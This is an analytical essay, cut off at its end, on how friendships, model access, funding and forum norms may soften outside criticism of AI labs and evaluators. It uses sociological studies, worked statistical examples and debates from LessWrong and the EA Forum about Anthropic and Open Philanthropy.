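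If Dan cheats Emma and they have no friends in common, all she can do is stop dealing with him. If their friends all know one another, Dan may lose the goodwill of the whole group. Economists and sociologists have used this idea to explain why traders on New York's diamond exchanges keep their word.

A closed group can enforce bad norms as easily as good ones. It could punish researchers for hiding awkward results or for embarrassing their friends. *Social Capital*, a review by Portes (1998), discusses both the harms and the benefits of these processes. The punishment can come from people outside the lab, which matters for outside scrutiny because a critic with no friends at Anthropic may share an office with someone who has several.

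Personal ties may also affect who criticises a lab first. Granovetter described a study in which Becker found that central figures led in adopting public health programmes that seemed safe and uncontroversial, while people at the margins led when a programme seemed risky. Becker thought central figures were more concerned about protecting their professional reputations. If harsh criticism of a well-liked lab is risky, the first people to take it up will probably be on the fringes of the community. But Granovetter noted that truly marginal people can hardly spread anything, and suspected that people with many acquaintances in different groups were best placed to do so.

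In *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, Uzzi (1997) studied business relationships that are also social ones. Firms with such relationships saved time, adapted better and found it easier to reach agreements that suited both sides. Past some threshold, though, close relationships could cut them off from information outside their network or leave them vulnerable to sudden changes. In a statistical study of firms making better-quality dresses in New York, Uzzi (1996) found that firms organised in networks were more likely to survive than firms that dealt with everyone at arm's length, but that this advantage also reversed past a threshold.

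An evaluator whose colleagues all have friends at the same lab might similarly be very good at interpreting its technical reports but unlikely to think of an objection that would be obvious to a labour lawyer. But Uzzi was measuring firms' own success. A dressmaker that loses touch with the market loses customers, and eventually it either notices or closes. A research nonprofit whose funders belong to the same network as its staff could be out of touch for years before anything forced it to change.

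### Five routes to softer criticism

Suppose an evaluator learns that a lab cut short a safety test before launching a model, and she publishes an account milder than the facts justify. A personal tie could have caused this in several ways.

A reviewer might blur a criticism she believes is fair because a friend ran the test and she doesn't want to hurt him. If so, she would probably be harsh about a team in which she knows nobody, and the lab's critics could solve the problem by giving the review to somebody else.

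A critic who holds back for fear of exclusion is protecting herself, because she expects fewer invitations or a chilly reception at the next conference. She could have this fear without a friend at the lab, as long as her community would disapprove of the criticism, and a replacement from the same community would have it too. Publishing anonymously would help her, but it would do little for a critic who is sparing a friend, because the friend would be hurt whoever wrote the criticism.

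A charitable reading is harder to detect because the evaluator believes what she writes. She knows the engineer is careful, so she assumes he had a good reason to stop the test. She may be right, since his character is evidence that a stranger wouldn't have. But even careful people cut tests short when someone else sets the deadline. Hiding the names of the people involved might help, though a well-connected evaluator could often guess them.

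She and the engineer might also share an assumption, such as that a responsible company must launch quickly or lose its influence to a careless one. She would then ask whether the test was good enough for the launch, but not whether the company should have launched at all. Only someone who doesn't share the assumption is likely to ask that. The two needn't have met, since they could have picked up the assumption separately from the same training programme.

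Or she complains privately to the engineer, who gets the test extended, and she barely mentions the problem in her report. The model's users may be better off than if she had published, particularly if the lab's leaders listen to friends and ignore strangers, as Granovetter's remarks about leaders would suggest. But other labs don't learn from the mistake, policymakers see a cleaner record than the lab deserves, and the lab's managers come to expect that outsiders will handle the next lapse quietly too.

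Her drafts would help distinguish some of these explanations. If her private notes are harsher than her report, she was probably sparing someone, worried about her own position or dealing with the matter privately. If the notes are just as mild, a charitable reading or a shared assumption is more likely. Critics' accounts of their own restraint also warrant caution, because critics can report what they decided to leave out but not what never struck them as a problem.

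### One judge or ten

A tie can make a judge better informed and more lenient at the same time, so it matters how the two effects compare. Suppose outsiders have to score a lab's safety practices, and there is a correct score. Each judge's error has two parts. Bias is the amount by which judges of her kind are too generous on average. The rest is random error, which varies from judge to judge and averages zero. If you square the total error and take the average, the random part cancels out of every term except its own square, which leaves a simple formula:

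expected squared error = bias² + variance

A judge's expected squared error is the square of her bias plus her variance, which is the square of the standard deviation of her scores. Suppose a judge with no ties to the lab has no bias but a standard deviation of 4, because she has to guess a lot from outside. Her expected squared error is 0 + 16 = 16. A judge with friends at the lab is 2 points too generous on average, but she knows more, so her standard deviation is only 2. Her expected squared error is 4 + 4 = 8. If there is only one judge, the one with friends at the lab is the better choice in this example.

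If the judges' random errors are independent, averaging ten scores reverses the comparison. It divides the variance by ten but leaves the bias unchanged, because every tied judge errs in the same direction. The expected squared error is then 16/10 = 1.6 for ten untied judges and 4 + 4/10 = 4.4 for ten tied judges.

| Number of judges | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
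| 10 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

With these numbers, the two kinds of panel are equally good when each has three judges. Few outsiders can test a model before its release, but thousands can read about it afterwards, so a tie could be an advantage in a lone evaluator with special access and a disadvantage in the wider public debate.

A panel of eight untied judges and two tied ones does slightly better than a panel of only one kind. Its expected squared error is 1.52, because the tied judges add a little inside knowledge and very little bias. With five of each, the error rises to 2.0. In *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital*, a study of small-business lending, Uzzi found that firms with a mix of close and arm's-length relationships with banks got loans more easily and more cheaply. The parallel is too loose to rely on, because those borrowers wanted cheap credit, while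 the public wants an accurate verdict.

The weakest assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. Untied judges may all rely on the same published documents, in which case an omission would mislead all of them and the panel would be much less useful than its size suggests. If the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.2, the expected squared error of ten untied judges rises from 1.6 to 4.48, slightly worse than the tied panel's 4.4. If the tied judges' errors are equally correlated, the tied panel's expected squared error rises to 5.12, and the untied panel is again slightly more accurate.

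If readers knew that tied judges were 2 points too generous, they could subtract the 2 points. The error of ten tied judges would then fall to 0.4, lower than that of any other panel of ten here. But the size of the bias is much harder to find out than whether a friendship exists.

### What a critic's silence is worth

When personal ties soften criticism, they often do so by leading people to say nothing. A panel's average score doesn't reflect this silence because it includes only the scores that judges give. People often find it reassuring when those who know a lab well don't complain, but how reassuring this should be depends on how often they would have complained if something were wrong.

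In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, 300 are misbehaving. A critic with no personal ties to them stays silent 40% of the time when a lab is misbehaving, perhaps because she doesn't find out, and 90% of the time when it isn't. She is therefore silent about 120 of the misbehaving labs and 630 of the others. Of the 750 labs she is silent about, 120 are misbehaving, so her silence about a lab lowers the probability that it is misbehaving from 30% to 16%.

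In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, 300 are misbehaving. A critic with personal ties to the labs stays silent about 80% of those that are misbehaving and 95% of those that aren't, which comes to 240 bad labs and 665 good ones. Her silence is almost uninformative, because it lowers the probability that a lab is misbehaving only from 30% to about 27%.

In this example, a complaint from the tied critic is weaker evidence of misbehaviour than one from the untied critic. The tied critic speaks up about 60 bad labs and 35 good ones, so when she complains there is a 63% chance that the lab has misbehaved. The untied critic speaks up about 180 bad labs and 70 good ones, which makes the chance 72%. People tend to think that criticism from a friend of the lab must be serious because she had every reason to keep quiet, but her reluctance adds weight to a complaint only if it prevents unfair complaints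 more effectively than fair ones. For her complaint to be the stronger evidence here, she would have to criticise well-behaved labs less than about 3% of the time, instead of 5%.

These figures don't show how much more the tied critic knows. Suppose she finds out about misbehaviour 90% of the time, far more often than an untied critic could. Since she speaks up in only 20% of the bad cases, she keeps quiet about more than three-quarters of what she learns. If she published two-thirds of what she learns, she would expose as much misbehaviour as the untied critic does, and her silence would be about as informative as his.

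Silence from more friends may not be more reassuring either. If ten tied critics stayed silent, each for her own reasons, the probability of misbehaviour would fall to about 7%. If all ten stayed silent because their community frowns on attacking that lab, their silence would be no more informative than one critic's, and the probability would still be 27%.

### Friends who already agreed

All these figures are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers would have to measure how much a tie changes what a critic says, which is hard because people tend to form ties with those who already think like them (homophily).

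Researchers with friends at a lab can think better of it than other researchers do even if the friendships changed nobody's opinion. In a hypothetical group of 100 outside researchers, half think well of a lab and half think badly of it before any of them has met anyone there. People tend to make friends with those who agree with them, so 40 of the 50 admirers make friends at the lab but only 10 of the 50 sceptics do. If nobody changes their mind, a survey would find that 80% of the researchers with friends at the lab think well of it, compared with 20% of those without.

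Selection can also work in the opposite direction and hide a real effect. A suspicious investigator may seek out friends at a lab because she wants to know what it is doing, then soften as she gets to know them. If she started out much harsher than average, she could end up looking typical. Criticism can also end friendships, and if the harshest critics lose their friends at the lab, those who still have friends there will be the milder ones, even though friendship did not soften their criticism.

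Researchers who study company boards face the same problem. In a survey of that research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain that who sits on a board and what the board does depend on each other. They suggest reading the results of many studies as reflecting both how companies choose directors and what those directors then do. Later studies of boards, auditors and peer reviewers have found ways to measure some of these effects. Experimenters can avoid the problem by creating ties at random, but those ties are usually much weaker than a long friendship.

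For AI safety, the most promising natural comparison may be between what a critic wrote about a lab before and after a friend took a job there. One could also check whether her writing about other labs changed in the same way. The critic didn't choose the timing of the move, and because the friendship came first, the comparison would rule out the possibility that she befriended a lab employee because she already admired the lab. It could still mislead, since the friend may have joined because the lab had improved, or the two may have talked each other into a better opinion of it beforehand.

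The effect of a personal tie on people's opinions is probably hardest to measure for the strongest ties, which matter most. Granovetter pointed out that the stronger the tie between two people, the more alike they tend to be. A husband and wife who both worry about AI are likely to have had similar opinions before they married, so it is hard to tell how much of their agreement comes from the marriage.

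What to do about a panel that seems too lenient depends on whether friendship caused the leniency. If it did, replacing the members who have friends at the lab with others from the same community should make the panel stricter. If the members were lenient before they had friends there, the replacements may well be just as lenient, and the organisers would need to look for people who disagree with the community about AI.

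## What insiders say they hold back, and which criticisms their forums accept

Few critics let anyone see the drafts that would show what they left out of their published judgements. The nearest substitute is the accounts some people in the field have given of what they hold back, on personal blogs, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum).

### Admissions of restraint

In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, the blogger Brangus writes that many people who work on AI safety have consciously decided to criticise frontier labs less in public to stay on good terms with them. Brangus reports hearing this directly from many of them and names two motives, access to models and the hope of working with a lab later.

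"Many" could mean five people or fifty, and they spoke in private, so nobody can check what they said. The blogger also wanted readers to think less of Anthropic. But admitting to holding back made these people look timid, and few would invent that. Brangus also has friends at Anthropic but still criticised the company.

Some better-respected friends of the blogger complained that when they don't publicly criticise somebody in AI safety, many effective altruists and rationalists assume they are huge fans. If so, readers take silence for approval even when it is tactical. People can also take praise for one decision as a sign that a lab is good, even when the praise comes from someone who thinks badly of the lab overall. Brangus sometimes praises Anthropic for a particular good decision, partly so that its employees will see Brangus as a reasonable critic, but reports that employees sometimes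 use this sort of praise as evidence that their company is great.

Lightcone's leaders gave a longer account when they closed their Berkeley office. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces messages they had written to the office's members. Oliver Habryka had spent nearly a decade building infrastructure for the community and no longer trusted it. His doubts had grown greatly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. He thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and wrote that he could barely distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Few people knew the field's social world better than he did, but his place in it had not enabled him to judge their character.

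Habryka also thought that much research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was suspiciously hard to tell apart from work that made models more powerful. He suspected that researchers described their work as both to win credit with effective altruists, who were "socially close to a lot of top AI capabilities people". Many researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley, and that their ideas improved when they left or saw less of the community. He didn't know whether their work showed this. When somebody on LessWrong asked why distance might help, one commenter blamed an unclear, high-stakes status hierarchy. The commenter felt a strong need to adopt certain views and to display "good judgement", and thought the pressure had become harsher after FTX collapsed and money ran short.

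Some people also tried to restrain other people's criticism. In October 2022 Habryka wrote that several "pretty influential people" had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or to threaten their authors with moderation. One subject was OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment seriously, and the others, gene drives against malaria and research into raising human intelligence, were unrelated to labs. None of the people who complained had first posted a reply arguing for their own position. He thought they usually cared about reputation, and that people would have discussed most of these ideas openly on the site seven years earlier.

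The requests about OpenAI are good evidence that some influential people wanted less public criticism of a lab, but they don't show why. The senders may have had friends there or wanted to protect the community's image, as the requests about malaria and intelligence suggest. Habryka also warned readers about his own motives. He felt alienated as his social world became more professional, and he knew that people who feel that way often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring how things used to be.

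A smaller incident comes closer to showing the effect of friendship. At a happy hour, a forum writer asked several Anthropic employees about an assurance that the company seemed to have dropped. They agreed that it was a bit odd, and the conversation moved on. About a year later, the writer called the matter an extremely big deal and regretted having let it pass. The story mentions no grant or contract. The writer seems to have softened the criticism by delaying it, although plenty of people would drop an awkward subject at a party, even among strangers.

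### Access, standing and friendship

Most of this testimony is about motives that an evaluator with no friends at the labs could share. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026), an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, similarly reports that insiders said they could not publicly say or do anything against the labs without losing access to the labs' models. The adviser also quotes METR's chief executive, who told an interviewer that METR had done its early work under a confidentiality agreement and had no formal authority to alert anyone to a problem. Her statement is better evidence than an unnamed insider's because she spoke on the record, but it concerns a contract that would have bound a stranger too.

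Funding is another reason people hold back. In a forum discussion about Open Philanthropy, Habryka guessed that its grantees took a slight risk if they criticised Anthropic. He thought they could safely mix praise with criticism, but not say that the company was harming the world and should stop. He believed the funder had become relaxed about criticism of OpenAI because their relations had already broken down after OpenAI's directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. If he was right, grantees' freedom to criticise a lab depended partly on the funder's relationship with it, though he blamed most of Open Philanthropy's caution on its main donor's politics. By his own account, Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, so he had reasons to resent it.

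Another participant in the discussion, who was more comfortable than Habryka with political compromise, still saw pressure to conform. This person thought people around the funder were expected to check with others before speaking or acting, and would be criticised far more readily for doing something risky than for doing nothing.

The writer who started the discussion agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money, and was troubled that senior people at Open Philanthropy were friends with senior people at Anthropic. Karnofsky's remark that selling his wife's shares would hardly reduce his own conflict supports Caplan's view. But the writer gave no example of a friendship that had changed a grant.

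Habryka gave an example of a personal tie that had made Open Philanthropy stricter about funding. He said the Alignment Research Center was no longer receiving its money because of the conflict of interest created by the relationship between Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. He later added that the Center and METR had mostly avoided the money themselves for this reason.

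Few insiders say they have softened criticism to spare a friend, but that is only weak evidence that it seldom happens. An evaluator who tones down a report to protect her access to a model can describe that as sensible strategy, because she needs the access to do her job. Admitting that she did it to spare a friend's feelings would sound like a failure of integrity. And if she read the friend's work too charitably without realizing it, she would have nothing to admit. If criticism stayed mild even after evaluators had guaranteed access and grantees had money from elsewhere, friendship or shared beliefs would be a better explanation than fear of losing access or funding.

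### People who say they speak freely

Many members of these circles would reject the idea that friendship keeps them quiet. In a 2026 argument about evaluators, one participant wrote that he had had roommates he disagreed with and that he would say so publicly. Rationalists admire such frankness, so attacking a friend's argument may raise a person's standing. Friends are also easier to criticise in one respect, because they already know the critic wishes them well. An Anthropic employee wrote in 2025 that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with EA, whereas one would expect the harshest critics to come from elsewhere if belonging to the same community silenced people.

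People who know each other do sometimes disagree in public. In a LessWrong discussion after the Lightcone office closed, Habryka said that he would put all of Google DeepMind's alignment work in the category of trying to make the field look legitimate. A researcher there called this "pretty wild" and listed projects that didn't fit, but agreed that a fair part of his own work did have that purpose and defended it. Habryka replied that he had got the idea from their own conversations. The researcher was surprised, thought Habryka had misunderstood him, and tried to work out which of his remarks could have caused this. They had evidently talked about the subject in private, and that didn't stop either of them from arguing about it in public.

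Carlsmith gave the most detailed testimony to the contrary when he moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. Under terms he settled in advance, Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he said he would keep the communications staff informally up to date. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted.

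He then wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try with what is known now. He expected to be more worried about misaligned AI than most of his new colleagues, and called Anthropic's former secret exit agreements bad.

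Evaluators outside the labs can be more reticent. The ControlAI adviser used Google to search three of their websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for the UK government's AI Security Institute, one for Apollo Research and two for METR. Evaluators may have good reasons to avoid the word, because they measure particular capabilities and might lose credibility by speculating. But a man about to join Anthropic wrote more openly about extinction than these organisations did, so how an institution sees its job may affect its openness more than whom its staff know.

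Carlsmith published his post before he started the job, so it is evidence only of how freely he wrote while he was still an outsider with a contract. He accepted that informal social pressure could restrict him after he joined, and that the company might be something of an echo chamber. He did not think he had a duty to object every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with. He was harshest about dangers that every leading lab shares, and milder about the complaint that Anthropic had quietly weakened its safety policy. He thought it plausible that the company's choices there had been reasonable, and noted that he hadn't looked into the details.

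Carlsmith's reasoning also drew on people he knew. Some critics think nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he also had a "reasonably strong intuition" that it was right for at least some of the people he knew to work at AI companies, including ones he considered worse than Anthropic. He named two Anthropic researchers as examples. This could be a sound argument, because someone who knows two conscientious people in such jobs has evidence that the jobs can be done conscientiously. But friendship could also make an employer seem more acceptable in the same way. Because he stated the premise, readers who have never met the two researchers can give it less weight.

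### Quoting a wedding website

In a 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said that she was no expert on effective altruism (EA), didn't identify with the terminology and thought the term a bit outdated. The article noted that her husband co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropies. An EA Forum member then listed the company's links to EA, including the house that Dario Amodei shared with Karnofsky and Christiano, and called it dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties. The post received a score of 283 and 88 comments.

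One commenter quoted Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website, which described them both as excited about effective altruism. The commenter conceded that Amodei might no longer identify with the movement, but found it hard to see her claim not to be an expert as anything but a lie.

Several people objected to the use of the wedding website. One thought the facts were probably right, but that ordinary people would find it obsessive and mean to contrast someone's wedding page with her corporate statements. Another said it would be considered a low blow in any circle he had belonged to, except perhaps against someone as powerful as Donald Trump. He said a fair number of people he had tried to recruit for leadership posts in EA had declined, partly because they didn't want people on the forum to scrutinise their personal lives. A third agreed, and feared that such scrutiny would favour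 people with certain personalities, as it does in politics.

Defenders of the quotation replied that they were using Amodei's earlier words to check and criticise what she had chosen to tell a journalist, not to criticise her personal life. One argued that people who lead a company with such influence over the future can't expect the privacy of an ordinary colleague. Another pointed out that a wedding website is hardly confidential, since couples write one for perhaps hundreds of guests and often leave it public.

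The defenders had the better argument about privacy, but the website added little evidence. Her enthusiasm in 2017 can't show how she describes herself in 2025. It does make it hard to believe that she knew little about the subject, but so did her marriage to one of its leading figures, which Wired had already reported. As one participant noted, being married to an expert does not make someone an expert, and many knowledgeable people would sincerely decline to call themselves one.

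The original post also used details from private life, citing a shared house. Its most thorough critic mainly questioned the relevance of the house and some early charity pledges, arguing that they were more than ten years old. That was wrong about the house, since Open Philanthropy's disclosure shows that Amodei, Karnofsky and Christiano still lived there in 2017.

The Anthropic employee who mentioned opposition from EA also wrote that the quotations gave a fairly misleading picture of the company and that he wouldn't have used them himself. He thought some of the comments were uncharitable, because a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by searching through old statements. He was publicly criticizing his company's president, though he was careful not to blame the president alone.

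Defending Anthropic can evidently hurt someone's reputation on the EA Forum too. One participant accused another of a history of making excuses for the company. The accused replied with links to every forum comment and tweet in which he had mentioned Anthropic, to show that he seldom wrote about it, and said he was surprised by how many people had voted for the accusation.

### Calling a company untrustworthy

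In November 2025 another writer published a long post calling Anthropic untrustworthy. The writer covered the company's broken or abandoned assurances, its lobbying and its governance, and urged staff to demand answers from their leaders. A reader on the EA Forum largely agreed and thanked the writer for laying out so much explicitly.

On LessWrong, one commenter accepted in a prominent reply that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that it was useful to have the evidence in one place. But he believed the post was meant more to lower trust in Anthropic than to find out what had happened there, and he expected much of it to be "spun" uncharitably. He said that calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" told him very little unless the author specified whether the comparison was with other labs, companies in general or some fixed standard. He added that leaders sometimes change their minds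 and that a good critic would try to distinguish this from deceit. He advised people to treat the post as a collection of links and ignore most of the narrative.

The author asked which passages were unfair. The critic first said the problem ran through the entire post, because he found it hard to tell the evidence from the author's inferences. When pressed, he picked out some claims, including one that Anthropic was as focused on commercial success as OpenAI. He said the two companies might divide their staff, computing power or executives' time quite differently, and he couldn't tell whether the author knew if they did. The author then complained, using the critic's own words, that his comment looked like an attempt to lower trust in the author. The critic accepted that he had not fully met his own standard, but thought a casual comment deserved more latitude than a prominent post with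 a strong headline.

The critic had also remarked that the author and another writer whose work he distrusted were both Russian, and wondered whether people in Russia learn to assume bad faith from the powerful. The author protested that this was an attack on his origins, and the critic edited his comment. The thread had begun with a complaint about uncharitable readings of Anthropic's leaders, but it soon included speculation about their accuser's psychology. Another participant disliked such speculation about anyone, including Anthropic's staff, the author and the critic, and thought the post's best quality was its reliance on facts.

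The critic disclosed more about his interests than most people do. He was friends with Habryka, whom the same author had recently attacked, and with the founders of a biotechnology company the author had also criticised. About two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. His friendships could explain his annoyance with the author, but his shares gave him no obvious reason to defend Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. He had also made similar complaints about the author's other two attacks. On balance, this suggests he believed in the standard he was applying, although irritation on behalf of his friends may have made him apply it more firmly.

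The author described ties that pushed him in opposite directions. He had not planned to publish his accusations against Habryka until a housemate persuaded him to. He then published them before the start of a writing residency connected with Lightcone, because he did not want to use skills he might gain from Lightcone against it. The prospect of being Lightcone's guest apparently made him feel that he should publish beforehand or not at all.

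Lightcone's leaders have also noticed this effect of hospitality. Their conference venue, Lighthaven, mostly charges its users, unlike the free office. In a later comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a team member wrote that charging makes the social dynamics less strange and less sycophantic.

### Whether a shared house is fair evidence

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, the ControlAI adviser argued that evaluators' independence depends on how their organisations are set up, not on whether any one person is independent. The adviser said that evaluators whose culture resembles a lab's will test for the same failures as the lab. If their social circles overlap too much, they will want their assessments to look reasonable to friends at the lab, and if they might work there one day, harsh criticism could hurt their careers. The adviser's examples, mostly staff who had previously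 worked at labs, included the head of safety at the US government's institute, who had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive.

A commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, because few other people understand it. He thought critics should point to specific decisions that evaluators had made or failed to make, and he called inferring harm from whom they knew "guilt-by-association". He considered the report that evaluators feared losing access to models a much better criticism.

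The adviser answered that evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely. Housemates who chose each other and have worked together are more likely to think alike than two random people, and one person who disagrees with his roommates doesn't refute that. People also conceal things, so outsiders need evidence that is hard to fake, even if it is less accurate. The adviser claimed to have been polite because the article had not linked to public information about marriages.

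The commenter didn't deny that a shared house was evidence, but he worried about where such inferences would end. The article had cast doubt on Apollo because two of its co-founders left for Goodfire, a startup that studies how models work internally. Goodfire was in turn suspect because its work might help companies build better models. He thought a critic could use that method to connect almost anyone with something objectionable, so it was best not to start.

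Both had a point, but the adviser was wrong to call the inference from the shared house trivial. Living together does make it more likely that two people hold similar opinions, though they may have agreed before they moved in. It is much weaker evidence of whether one of them would go easy on the other's company years later. The shared house is a reason to ask Christiano about the friendship, or to look more closely at how he handled decisions about Anthropic, but it is poor evidence that he handled one badly.

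The commenter's alternative, judging evaluators by their behaviour, has a bigger flaw. When a tie softens criticism, people outside the organisation often can't see the result, such as a paragraph that an evaluator deleted or a test she decided not to run. Critics who could discuss only visible decisions would be able to challenge a false result that an evaluator published, but they would often miss a true one that she left out. The adviser's argument about structure avoids this problem because it doesn't require proof that a particular evaluator went easy on a lab.

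### Money, motives and private life

In these disputes, people readily accepted criticism of an organisation's actions. The critic of the November 2025 post agreed that Anthropic had behaved badly in several ways, and the evaluators' defender took the fear of losing access seriously. Most objections were to judging character from conduct or relationships. Readers objected to "untrustworthy" because it seemed to sum up a company's character, and to the use of the wedding website and the shared house because private life seemed the wrong place to look for evidence.

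Members seem more comfortable discussing money. A LessWrong reader asked Carlsmith why he felt able to accept Anthropic shares when his job might require him to conclude that further training was unsafe. In the wedding-website thread, one participant explained at length how future donations from Anthropic's shareholders could lead effective altruists to spare Anthropic and be harsher on OpenAI. The participant added that others might keep quiet for fear of offending a funder, even if that funder would never have punished them. They described this as a conflict of interest for the whole movement and suggested a barrier between such donors and the people who award grants.

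People also disclose their own friendships, as the owner of the OpenAI shares did, but pointing out someone else's seems to cause offence. Readers therefore learn most about the friendships of scrupulous people, who may need the least watching.

Replies to Carlsmith suggest how members treat an accusation about motives. One reader claimed that he was tying himself in knots to justify a job that he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. When the reader counted the votes, 16 people had disagreed with that comment and three had agreed, while the post itself had six votes of disagreement and three of agreement. Somebody explained that the comment, besides disputing the argument, implied that Carlsmith was rationalising an immoral choice. This is plausible, but with so few votes the difference could easily be chance, and some voters may simply have found the comment wrong.

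However, many people defended the use of the wedding website, and the accusation that another member made excuses for Anthropic was popular. The forums allow personal criticism, but it is controversial, so anyone who raises a friendship can expect to spend time defending the decision to mention it.

### Ordinary fairness

Members might react this way even if none of them had ever met anyone from a lab. Most decent people would want strong evidence before calling someone a liar, would hesitate to quote her wedding website, and would think it unfair to condemn an auditor because of a former housemate.

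Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The critic of the November 2025 post had made similar complaints when its author attacked companies and people other than Anthropic. The recruiter who disliked using the wedding website gave a practical reason unrelated to protecting a lab.

Other evidence fits less well. Outside the forums, people ordinarily consider the marriages and living arrangements of those in positions of trust relevant. Wired mentioned Amodei's husband without apology, and Open Philanthropy considered Karnofsky's housemates relevant enough to disclose. It is similarly relevant if an evaluator lives with someone who works at the lab she evaluates. If Habryka was right that Open Philanthropy tolerated harsher criticism of OpenAI after their relations collapsed, an important institution was not applying the same standard to criticism of every lab.

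A standard of evidence can also favour labs without anyone intending it to. In a LessWrong argument that touched on the labs, one member proposed that anyone who writes something likely to make readers think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. His opponent called this a selective demand for rigour that would make the community's picture of other people much too positive. Suppose members know ten favourable and ten unfavourable facts about a lab, and can document four of each. If only criticism needs documents, readers will see ten favourable facts and four unfavourable ones, even if everyone is honest and nobody is protecting a friend.

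The member who wanted sources answered that strict standards improve criticism without softening it, and that a community's criticism has more effect when people can rely on it. He would have accepted an attack twice as harsh if its author had substantiated it. This reply is strong where documents exist but much weaker for what an engineer tells his housemate, because she usually can't cite it without exposing him. The rule therefore has the greatest effect on the private knowledge that is the best argument for having friends at a lab. Requiring the same evidence for praise would remove the imbalance between praise and criticism, but it would leave readers with fewer facts of either kind.

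The threads don't show whether friendship shaped these standards or merely benefits from them. Either way, anyone who suspects an evaluator of going easy on a friend has to bring up the friendship to say so, and that is one of the criticisms that draw more backlash on these forums.

### What the posts leave out

Most people who hold back criticism do not write publicly about doing so, and people who have never felt pressure to hold back are unlikely to write about that either. The public accounts therefore show that some people have softened their criticism and that others have spoken harshly despite their ties, but not how common either is. Several of the people who gave these accounts also had reasons to exaggerate. The ControlAI adviser recommended that people who fund evaluations consider ControlAI instead, and Carlsmith was explaining a decision he had already made.

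Some unwelcome criticism also disappears from the forums. An anonymous member once posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* on the EA Forum. One reader suspected that Anthropic was already considering the point and wasn't sure an anonymous post was needed. Another didn't like the post but wanted somebody to write a more detailed one, since newcomers seemed to think well of Anthropic by default because of its association with EA. The author replied that they didn't like it either and deleted most of it, though they still thought the subject was important. The post may simply have been bad, but readers can't judge that from what remains.

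LessWrong's moderators could provide better evidence than any of these posts by counting the requests they have received to remove criticism of each lab, and how many came from people with friends or money there. Habryka remembered several such requests from a short period in 2022. The people who sent them were not writing for an audience, so their requests would be better evidence of what they wanted to suppress than anything they have posted in public.

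## What ties have told outsiders about the labs

An engineer may tell a housemate things that no one could document in a forum post. The value of this information depends on whether it was true, whether outsiders had it early enough to act, whether anyone else could check it, and whether it reached the public. Three episodes are documented well enough to assess this way: an assurance about Anthropic's plans, the contracts that kept departing staff quiet, and Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board.

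### An assurance about the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". This surprised people who believed the company had promised not to lead the field. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion of the launch, they began to compare what they had heard.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. After talking to Dario Amodei, he had the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research but release only second-best ones,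 and would wait for a competitor to move before catching up. The writer who called Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025 reported that a former executive of FTX, another early investor, had the same impression.

Gwern disclosed the conversation about 17 months after it took place, explaining that Moskovitz seemed to see no problem in talking about it. Gwern had known something that mattered to anyone deciding whether to support or join Anthropic, and he seems to have kept it private out of ordinary discretion.

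The two accounts deserve some weight because both men heard Amodei directly and neither had an obvious reason to invent the story. The story also fit what Anthropic did at the time. The company trained its first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap with public models had narrowed. Gwern pointed out that Claude 2 was still much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model.

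Anthropic's written statements were vaguer. In one line of an essay, the company said it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Amodei said in a podcast interview that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than other organisations, but should work with models reasonably close to the state of the art. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the company's growth to its safety measures but did not require it to stay behind its competitors. In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

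A stranger who had read only these documents would have had little reason to expect lasting restraint. Their private understanding of the commitment interfered with how two participants in the discussion read Anthropic's scaling policy. Gwern concluded from the discussion that he should have read the policy more carefully. The other participant already believed in the commitment when reading it, and so took it to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier.

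### Whether Claude 3 broke it

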